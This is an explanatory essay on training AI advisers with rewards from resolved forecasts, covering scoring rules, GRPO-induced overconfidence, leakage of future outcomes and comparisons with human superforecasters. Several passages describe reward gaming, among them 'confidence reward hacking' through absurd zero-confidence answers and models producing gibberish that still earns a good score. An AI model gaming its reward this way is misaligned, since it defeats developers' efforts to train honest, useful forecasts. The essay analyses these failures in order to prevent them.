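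*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies simulation to advice with consequences for society, including economic policy. A language model lists events that could follow from the adviser's answer, then events that could follow from those, each with a rough likelihood, time frame and severity. It then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The adviser uses this feedback to revise its answer, and training can then teach it to give answers like the revised one directly.

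The simulator in this method receives the adviser's full answer, and it can be the same model as the adviser. When GPT-4o-mini did both jobs, the revised answers beat those from a standard step-by-step prompt in 55% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark. But the benchmarks tested whether responses to risky requests were safe, so these results don't show that the simulated events would have happened. Sun and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. For the minister's question, a simulator given a confident argument for sanctions may generate the talks that the adviser predicted. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the simulator only the decision and its terms, without the adviser's forecast and reasons.

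### Outcome bias

People use outcomes badly as evidence about advice, even when the outcome is real and everyone agrees on it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles together with their results. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good.

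The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and found the effect named in the title. Lewis and Simmons (2020) describe the tendency as pervasive.

Users can reasonably adjust their ratings somewhat for the outcome, because they rarely know everything that went into the advice. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and the policies that good advisers recommend succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for bad advisers. After one failure, the probability that the adviser is good should fall from 50% to 40%, so a minister who sacks the adviser at that point has overreacted.

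Part of the problem is luck, which more cases would average out. If talks follow sanctions 30% of the time, they follow in at least two out of three cases about 22% of the time. When that happens, an adviser who always predicts talks has a better record than one who never does. Over 25 cases, the chance of a misleading majority falls to about 2%. A foreign ministry rarely has 25 comparable cases, but a company that trains on many users' decisions might.

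More cases don't help when the rating ignores how much was at stake. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a 5% chance of losing 50 units. It saves 2.5 units on average, so it is well worth taking, but 95% of the time the loss wouldn't have happened anyway and the money looks wasted. If users give a thumbs up whenever the advice looks right afterwards, advice to take the precaution gets one 5% of the time and advice to do nothing gets one 95% of the time. Training on these ratings would teach the model to advise against sensible precautions.

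Hiding the outcome from raters would remove the bias, but they would go back to judging advice by how good it looks. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge that assessed advice without regard to its results ranked the system with the worst outcomes highest, apparently because it favoured fluent answers that recommended too much. That result comes from one task and one family of judges, and the researchers defined the outcomes themselves. If an AI judge is shown the outcome, it may overlook errors in reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct, a tendency that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among the known biases of AI judges.

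A simulator can run the same decision many times, while the real world supplies only one outcome for each decision. A rater could look at a hundred simulated futures of the sanctions policy, with talks in 30 of them, and judge the advice against the whole set. For the precaution, the rater would see the five disasters it prevented next to the 95 cases in which it was unnecessary. This removes the luck of a single result, but it introduces the simulator's errors, which can make the proportions wrong.

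## How a resolved forecast becomes a reward

Raters who know the outcome tend to judge advice by how things turned out, even when the result was luck. If an adviser model states a probability, developers can replace the rater with a formula that scores the probability against what happened, and train the model on that score. They need to choose the formula carefully, because some plausible ones give a model a better score for stating a probability closer to 0 or 1 than its actual estimate.

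### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose an event has a chance p of happening, given the information in the prompt, and the model reports q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. On average, that comes to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the model reports. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting any q other than p makes the expected score worse. In the sanctions case, the candid answer's average of 0.21 is p(1 − p), and the flattering answer's average of 0.37 is that 0.21 plus (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16.

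The log score is another proper scoring rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so it equals ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. As q rises, the expected score changes at the rate

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

This rate is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest at q = p. The candid answer scores −0.61 on average, and the flattering one scores −0.95.

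Other natural-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose developers penalized the model by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. An honest 30% forecast on the sanctions would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 0% would receive only 0.30. Training would therefore teach the model to forecast 0% for every unlikely event.

The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. If the chance of war is 5%, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, the same as a forecast of 46% when the chance is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the war forecast is about 13 times as large as for the other. This suits a minister, for whom hearing 1% instead of 5% for a war is a much worse error than hearing 46% instead of 50%. But the log score has no lower limit, so a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. In *Future-as-Label*,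 Turtel and colleagues used the log score but kept forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes the worst possible score about −6.9.

### How much one outcome can teach

These advantages hold only on average. In the three out of ten sanctions cases where talks follow, the flattering forecast gets a better Brier score than the candid one by 0.40. The candid forecast does better by the same margin in the other seven.

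Telling good forecasting from luck takes many questions. As a rule of thumb, a forecaster's lead is convincing once it is twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance leaves in an average. If one forecaster gives the true probability p and the other is off by d, this takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² independent questions. When the true probability is 30%, that means 21 questions against a forecast of 70%, but about 340 against a forecast of 40%. The second number is larger because the expected lead is only 0.01 per question, while individual outcomes still move the scores by much more.

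Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so developers don't need 340 sanctions cases. A model that gives too much weight to announced deadlines will lose points on questions about elections, court rulings and mergers, and training on those questions may correct the error before the model is given any about sanctions. How well such corrections transfer to other topics has to be tested.

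The questions also need to be independent, and political questions often aren't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts American politics in 2025 from a date before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain would do very well on the whole set of questions if that candidate won, and badly otherwise. If developers compare many models on such a set, the top scorer is likely to be one that gambled and got lucky. Training on a single eventful year carries a similar risk, since the model may learn that year's surprises instead of how to forecast.

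### The training loop

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in the following steps:

1. They freeze a collection of English-language news at a cutoff date, leaving out articles with missing or ambiguous dates.
2. From this material alone, an automated pipeline writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve after the cutoff.
3. The model in training, called the predictor, receives the question and dated text from before the cutoff. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability, and it does this four times independently.
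4. A separate language model, the resolver, reads later sources and decides whether the event happened.
5. A program computes the log score of each of the four forecasts.
6. GRPO makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more probable.

Each update used 32 events. The training forecasts had cutoff dates between July 2024 and January 2025, and the test forecasts began in February 2025. All the events were over before training started, so forecasts could be scored without waiting for the outcomes.

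Step 6 looks like this for the sanctions question if the model samples forecasts of 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. Each forecast's advantage is its log score minus the group's average.

| Sampled forecast | Advantage without talks | Advantage with talks | Average if talks have a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.35 | −0.59 | +0.07 |
| 30% | +0.22 | −0.18 | +0.10 |
| 40% | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| 70% | −0.63 | +0.66 | −0.24 |

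If talks don't happen, training favours the 20% forecast, and if they do, it favours the 70% forecast. The honest forecast of 30% does best only in the last column, which training approximates over many questions.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses only the confidence values that the model happens to sample. The model therefore learns nothing from forecasts it never makes. If it always gives the minister the same flattering figure, something else must get it to try other figures before outcomes can correct it.

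The resolver was Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model that training did not change. It was not shown the forecasts, so a persuasive argument from the predictor could not affect its answer. Unlike an AI judge that rereads the adviser's evidence, it had information the adviser could not have had. It could still misread a news report. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for another automated method of resolving questions.

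Such errors distort forecasts of rare events the most. If the resolver reversed 5% of its answers at random, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 30% chance would rise only to 32%, but for an event with a 1% chance it would rise to about 6%. A model trained on these answers would learn to exaggerate small risks.

Turtel and colleagues also discarded events that the resolver could not settle with high confidence. This removes some errors but could introduce a bias, because newspapers more reliably report that talks took place than that they didn't. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and the resolver confirms all 30 but cannot settle 20 of the other 70. Once those 20 are discarded, 30 of the remaining 80 questions (37.5%) resolve to "yes", and the model would learn to forecast that rate instead of 30%.

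### Why GRPO needed changing

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For forecasts, this pushes the model towards overconfidence, as a group of two forecasts shows.

Suppose the chance of talks is 30% and the model samples forecasts of 10% and 30%. Without talks, the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09, so the 10% forecast is better by 0.08. With talks, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49, so the 30% forecast is better by 0.32. If developers only subtract the group's average, the 30% forecast has an advantage of −0.04 in seven cases out of ten and +0.16 in the other three. Its average advantage is +0.02, so training favours the correct forecast.

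Dividing by the standard deviation turns all these advantages into −1 or +1. The 30% forecast now averages −0.4, because it loses more often than it wins and the size of its wins no longer counts. Training moves the model's forecast to 10% and then towards zero.

Larger groups don't remove the problem. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this on simulated events with known probabilities. A simple model trained with standard GRPO learned to give the lowest available probability to every event less than 50% likely and the highest to every event more than 50% likely. They then trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.29 with GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation and 0.04 without it. Both versions were on the right side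 of 50% about equally often, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the same problem with real events. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and rewarded it with the negative Brier score. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share fell to 7.9%. Some extreme forecasts are justified because some market questions are nearly settled, but the model gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, after reasoning only that it was very unlikely.

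The researchers also tried ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and involves no division. Both changes let one very bad forecast count for more than several slightly good ones, which is how a proper scoring rule discourages overconfidence.

Without the division, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or trailed off into fragments. The Brier score depends only on the final number, so nonsense that ends in a good forecast earns as much as a careful argument. The researchers subtracted points for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations, and gave the worst possible score to any answer without a readable probability. These penalties made the nonsense rarer but did not eliminate it. A minister needs reasons as well as a number, and the Brier score does not measure the quality of the reasons.

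### Rewarding confidence along with the answer

A yes-or-no question specifies the outcome to forecast, but an open question, such as who will mediate the talks, requires the model to choose an answer and state its confidence in it. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then receives 0.1 on average, while saying "I don't know" receives 0. A correct answer also receives the same reward whether the model states 10% or 99% confidence, so this reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

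Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

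The c term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a serious answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings the problem back even with the c term, since the 60% answer then averages −0.07, still below the absurd answer's 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) and found that it can arise on practical datasets. They also worked out which rewards prevent it. Some of these penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, so developers can choose which mistake they would rather risk.

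Turtel and colleagues could safely use the log score in *Future-as-Label* because every question named the event in advance. An adviser model that chose its own predictions could score well by predicting only obvious outcomes.

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with plain right-or-wrong training on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with right-or-wrong training, but the calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with their reward, 0.46 with right-or-wrong training and 0.40 for the original model, so some of the benefit carried over to new topics, but much of it was lost.

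Right-or-wrong rewards don't always make calibration worse. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which had much more of this training. R1 left fewer factual questions unanswered (81, against 480 for V3), but its calibration error was lower on the questions both models attempted (0.32, against 0.50). In two families of smaller models, calibration was worse after reasoning training. Most of that decline, and nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions, occurred while the models were learning to imitate a reasoning model's answers, before they received any right-or-wrong reward.

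A calibrated reward can also discourage a model from guessing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used Damani and colleagues' formula to train a model on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its samples. Under this formula, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so training does little to encourage such guesses. Adding another point for a correct answer raised that average to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%, without lowering the Brier-based score.

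Chandak and colleagues prefer open questions partly because their outcomes are less noisy. A model that reasons badly will often answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, but it will seldom guess the answer to an open question, such as who the next prime minister will be. Still, training on open questions alone did not improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts, so the researchers trained it on both kinds.

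### Waiting for events or replaying them

The safest way to score a forecast is to ask about something that hasn't happened yet, because the outcome can't leak. But GRPO needs forecasts from the current version of the model at every update, and the training run in *Future-as-Label* had 160 updates. If each update had to wait two weeks for its events, the run would take about six years. With questions like the minister's, which resolve after six months, it would take 80 years. Asking all the questions on the first day would avoid waiting at each update, but every forecast would come from the untrained model.

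When developers use events that are already over, they don't have to wait for outcomes, and they can reuse the same question with each new version of the model. But they have to hide from the model everything that happened after the forecast date. Leaked information inflates the scores of a finished model. It does more harm during training, because the reward then reinforces reasoning that finds or recalls the answer. Chandak and colleagues found that when they left hints about the answers in their training questions, training made the model worse at forecasting.

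### What the model already remembers

A model's original training text may include the outcome. Developers try to prevent this by choosing events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when that text supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that a published cutoff marks when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and that the model may still know about later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. It could have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

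Turtel and colleagues state in *Future-as-Label* that all their training events resolved after the model's cutoff. This is hard to verify for Qwen3. Chandak and colleagues note that its developers published no cutoff date and that the models output inconsistent ones. The only firm limit on the cutoff is the model's release in April 2025, which came after all of the training forecasts.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort the scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes leakage as a shift from the honest forecast towards the true outcome. If the forecast moves a fraction w of the way, its Brier score falls to (1 − w)² of the honest score. Suppose a model's honest forecast is a 30% chance of talks, no talks took place, and a faint memory of this lowers the forecast to 15%. The score falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, so moving halfway to the outcome gives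 three quarters of the possible improvement.

A common check for memorized outcomes is to compare a model's performance on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that better performance on the earlier events can't distinguish memory from legitimate knowledge, because a model also knows more about the background to events near its cutoff. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on the older questions even when every question had resolved after the models' cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in performance exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one that could not have seen the outcomes.

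*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a language model to ignore later events fails because the model can't reliably determine when the information it learned became known.

### What the search engine lets through

Forecasting models usually get news articles along with the question, and many developers rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude articles published after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved forecasting questions. Google's filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. A language model rated how severe the leaks were. Its ratings matched human ratings about three quarters of the time, and most of the mismatches were by one step on the severity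 scale.

Some pages kept their original date after their content changed. A database of missile tests first published in 2017, for example, listed North Korean launches up to 2023. Other articles were unchanged but had a sidebar with recent headlines. A page could also reveal the answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war. On 93 questions with at least one revealing page, a model given the most serious leaks had an average Brier score of 0.11, against 0.24 with clean pages. The researchers picked these questions because their pages leaked information, so the effect on an ordinary set would be smaller.

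Search engines also use later knowledge to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page is old, the selection gives the model clues about which topics will become important.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against leaked answers by filtering searches by date, having a language model remove pages with later content, limiting other data tools to the same date, and blocking the websites that will announce the answer. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and showed the model only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. This is safer, but it also withholds the last month of legitimate news, which may be the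 most informative for a question about negotiations.

Developers often do more to keep future information out of their test data than out of their training data. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used another model to find and exclude test questions whose news contained information from the future, but they describe no such check for the training questions.

### Questions written with hindsight

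The question itself can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, or the visitor could not yet know it. The same thing happens if a dataset from 2026 contains only resolved questions, including one about whether sanctions will bring a rival to talks by 2030. That question can have resolved early only if the talks took place. Developers can avoid this by using only questions whose deadline has passed, so that "no" was also a possible answer.

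Questions written from later news reports can give away their answers, because journalists mostly report what happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that in advance, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of this dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly from such clues.

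In *Future-as-Label*, the question writer saw only news from before the cutoff, which prevents this leak. Chandak and colleagues wrote their questions from articles that contained the answers, and more than 40% of the questions they first selected included the answer. A second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a simple text search removed the rest, though such a search can find a name but can't detect when a question is suspiciously detailed.

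Training can also leak information between questions. A model that has learned who won an election has an unfair advantage on an earlier question about the primaries. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues trained on the questions in chronological order, and only once, because a second pass let the model memorise the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues object that this order mainly teaches short-range forecasting, since the model always knows what happened just before. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between chronological and random order, so how much the leakage matters probably depends on how closely the questions are related.

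A foreign ministry could avoid many of these leaks by saving what it needs for a replay on the day an official asks about the sanctions: the question, the rule for resolving it and copies of the available reports. Six months later, it could replay the case using a question and rule written without hindsight and reports that nobody has updated. It would still need a model whose training text ends before the outcome, so the saved cases will gradually become unusable as new models come with later cutoffs.

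## What models trained on resolved forecasts have achieved

Researchers have trained models with between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters on resolved forecasts, and in nearly every case the trained model forecast better than the original. Most of these gains are too large to be luck. There is weaker evidence that a small trained model can beat the best general models. AI forecasters now come close to the best human forecasters in tournaments, though stronger general models and better research tools probably account for most of that progress.

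### Gains over the untrained model

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) describes an early experiment with self-play, in which a model generates its own training material. Two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote two forecasts with reasoning for each of 9,427 Polymarket questions. The researchers trained each model to prefer whichever forecast had come closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1. Both were then level with GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 0.196.

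To check whether the extra training helped for other reasons, such as exposure to more news, the researchers trained control versions on the same material but picked the preferred forecast at random. Phi-4's control improved to 0.214, so about a third of Phi-4's gain did not come from learning from outcomes. DeepSeek-R1's control did not improve.

The method records which forecast was closer but not by how much. With two forecasts per question, this pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1 just as standard GRPO does, and the results fit that pattern. The trained DeepSeek-R1 had a nearly perfect score (below 0.05) on 33% of questions, up from 23%. It also missed badly (scoring above 0.5) on 8.5% of questions, up from 7.5%.

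In their later reinforcement-learning study, Turtel and colleagues got a larger gain from the same DeepSeek-R1 model. They trained their best system on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, and it combined seven forecasts for each test question. It scored 0.190 (lower is better), against 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the system closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Its lead over o1 was statistically significant, but that of a second trained model, which scored 0.192, was not.

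*Future-as-Label* has the largest drop in forecasting score, where lower is better. Turtel and colleagues' training cut Qwen3-32B's score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large and scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its score only to 0.239, so repeated sampling can't explain most of the gain.

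By the earlier rule of thumb, a drop is convincing if it is at least twice its standard error. In the self-play study, scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If that is typical, a drop on a test with n questions must be at least about 0.57/√n to be convincing. The table applies this threshold, which is probably too strict because it ignores that both models answered the same questions.

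| Model | Test questions | Before | After | Drop | Drop needed to rule out luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, self-play | 2,300 | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, self-play | 2,300 | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, reinforcement learning | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-32B, generated questions | 500 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus questions | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.068 | 0.033 |

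All five drops pass, but Qwen3-32B forecast very poorly before training, barely beating the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Always forecasting s, the share of questions that resolve to "yes", scores s(1 − s). If fewer than about 23% of the 293 Metaculus questions resolved to "yes", this constant forecast would have beaten the trained model too, but Turtel and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. In one Metaculus tournament in early 2025, 18.8% of similar questions resolved to "yes", according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026).

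Most of the researchers in these three studies work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that offers a platform for generating this kind of training data. Two other groups, with less direct commercial stakes, also found gains. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. They tested it on 230 events, many with more than two possible outcomes, and summed the squared errors across each event's possible outcomes, which gives higher scores than the ordinary Brier method. Training lowered the average score from 0.731 to 0.626, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Prediction-market traders still did better. On average, the probability they gave the actual outcome was 2.1 times the untrained model's and 1.5 times the trained model's.

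Chandak and colleagues at research institutes in Tübingen produced OpenForecaster-8B, which answers open questions as well as yes-or-no ones. It had a better Brier-based score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, on 302 open questions from May to August 2025. But GPT-OSS-120B did much better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

The recipe may also depend on the model and the task. When Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, the model's score got worse on one benchmark (from 0.731 to 0.765) and better on another (from 0.612 to 0.583). They suggest that training on preselected articles did not reward the model for finding its own. The trained model did make fewer searches and other tool calls than the untrained one. However, the recipe was a rival to their own method, and they may have tuned it less carefully.

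### Claims to beat the leading models

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model scored better than every leading model tested. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it make up to three web searches for each. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools (lower is better). By the rule of thumb above, a convincing lead on 265 questions would be about 0.035, more than 15 times the 0.002 lead reported. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a model would have earned by refusing to answer every question. When the researchers let models see the market's prices, the prices themselves scored 0.189.

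Training improved the small model itself, which is the stronger result. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted forecasts for nearly all questions, up from 79%. It cost about 1 cent per question, compared with 24 cents for Opus. Afifi and colleagues work at the company Future Principle and received computing credits from several suppliers.

One question in this test, similar to the minister's, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The forecast date was 11 June. The trained model first considered Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and soon lowered its estimate to 8%. It raised the estimate to 75% after finding an article about current negotiations. It then submitted 20% after identifying that the question required Trump to attend in person, while the talks were going through mediators. No such meeting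 took place. Opus 4.5 submitted 35% after two of its three searches returned nothing, and the market stood at 11%. The trained model got close to the market's forecast by reading the resolution rule carefully, but a single case can't show that training taught it to do so. The researchers also recorded the two attempts under slightly different conditions.

Mantic, a forecasting start-up, described a similar contest in the Thinking Machines post. It trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The tournament uses the log score, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty about the actual outcome earns 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from 65% to 69%. The post gives no margin of error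 for the lead over Gemini. Both companies benefit from the result, since Mantic makes AI forecasters and Thinking Machines provides the training service that Mantic used.

### Training, research and general progress

Mantic's experiment also suggests that good research and tools can help a model more than training does. Before the model forecasts, Mantic's research agents collect relevant material, and tools let the model combine several scenarios for when the event might happen. Training added 7 points with this help but only 3 without it, and the model trained without it never caught up with the untrained model that had it. For a foreign ministry, giving the model a better briefing might therefore improve its forecasts more than training would.

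Ye and colleagues tested finding articles and forecasting from them separately. When they gave the same forecaster articles found by the trained and untrained models, the trained model's articles improved its score by 0.011 to 0.016. Those articles also helped GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not been part of the training. When the trained and untrained models received identical articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. With no articles, it was better by 0.035. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and part of it was probably a general habit of giving more realistic numbers, which doesn't require knowing more about the subject.

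Newer models also forecast better without special training in forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated this improvement at about 0.016 Brier points a year. The two 14-billion-parameter models gained between 0.015 and 0.025 from outcome training, or roughly one to one and a half years of general progress. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that a ministry with a specially trained model would have to keep training newer models on outcomes to stay ahead.

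### How AI forecasters compare with people

The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. It mixes questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases, such as economic statistics. In October 2025, the best model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

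Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the significance of this result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their estimates. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, so the test may underrate them. The company has a financial interest in this conclusion, but a comparison with two-year-old human forecasts does need statistical adjustment, which becomes less reliable as the forecasts age.

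The questions from prediction markets have a different problem, which is that forecasters are given the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 had scored worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters. Parity between people and models on these questions may partly reflect both staying close to the market price.

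Tournaments on new questions avoid the outdated human baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI system came third. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the ranking. Even a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing start-ups, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such successes were closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

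Metaculus also runs a more direct contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with each side's forecasts combined. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new result leaves no evidence of a human lead, though it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

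These results are weak evidence for outcome training, because the leading systems mostly use general models from the large AI companies and add their own research methods. Mantic beat the combined forecast of Metaculus users in autumn 2025 without any fine-tuning. The start-ups' additions include combining models from different companies and buying access to paywalled data. Metaculus once estimated that such additions were worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a later estimate of about six months for the lead of specialised systems over ordinary chatbots.

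### Longer horizons and harder questions

The minister's question takes six months to resolve, but most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve sooner. In early 2026, Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark's resolved questions were mainly those with the shortest horizons. The test questions in *Do Your Own Research* resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date.

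Outcome training also seems to help with forecasts made weeks before an event. Ye and colleagues compared a model trained on several forecast dates per event with one trained on a single date. The extra dates improved the score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome, and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. Early forecasts leave more room for improvement, and "more than two weeks" was the longest category, so the trend may not hold for forecasts made six months ahead.

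Chandak and colleagues found that all models gradually did worse as the questions moved from May to August 2025, although OpenForecaster-8B kept its advantage over the untrained model. The decline probably reflects how out of date the models' own knowledge had become, because the news supplied to them always ended a month before resolution, so the wait between the latest news and the outcome didn't grow.

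People may still be better than AI at long-range questions, but none of these comparisons shows it. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. This is evidence that skill matters at long range, but the study did not compare people with AI. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three forecasts could be equally wrong, and nobody can score them before 2040.

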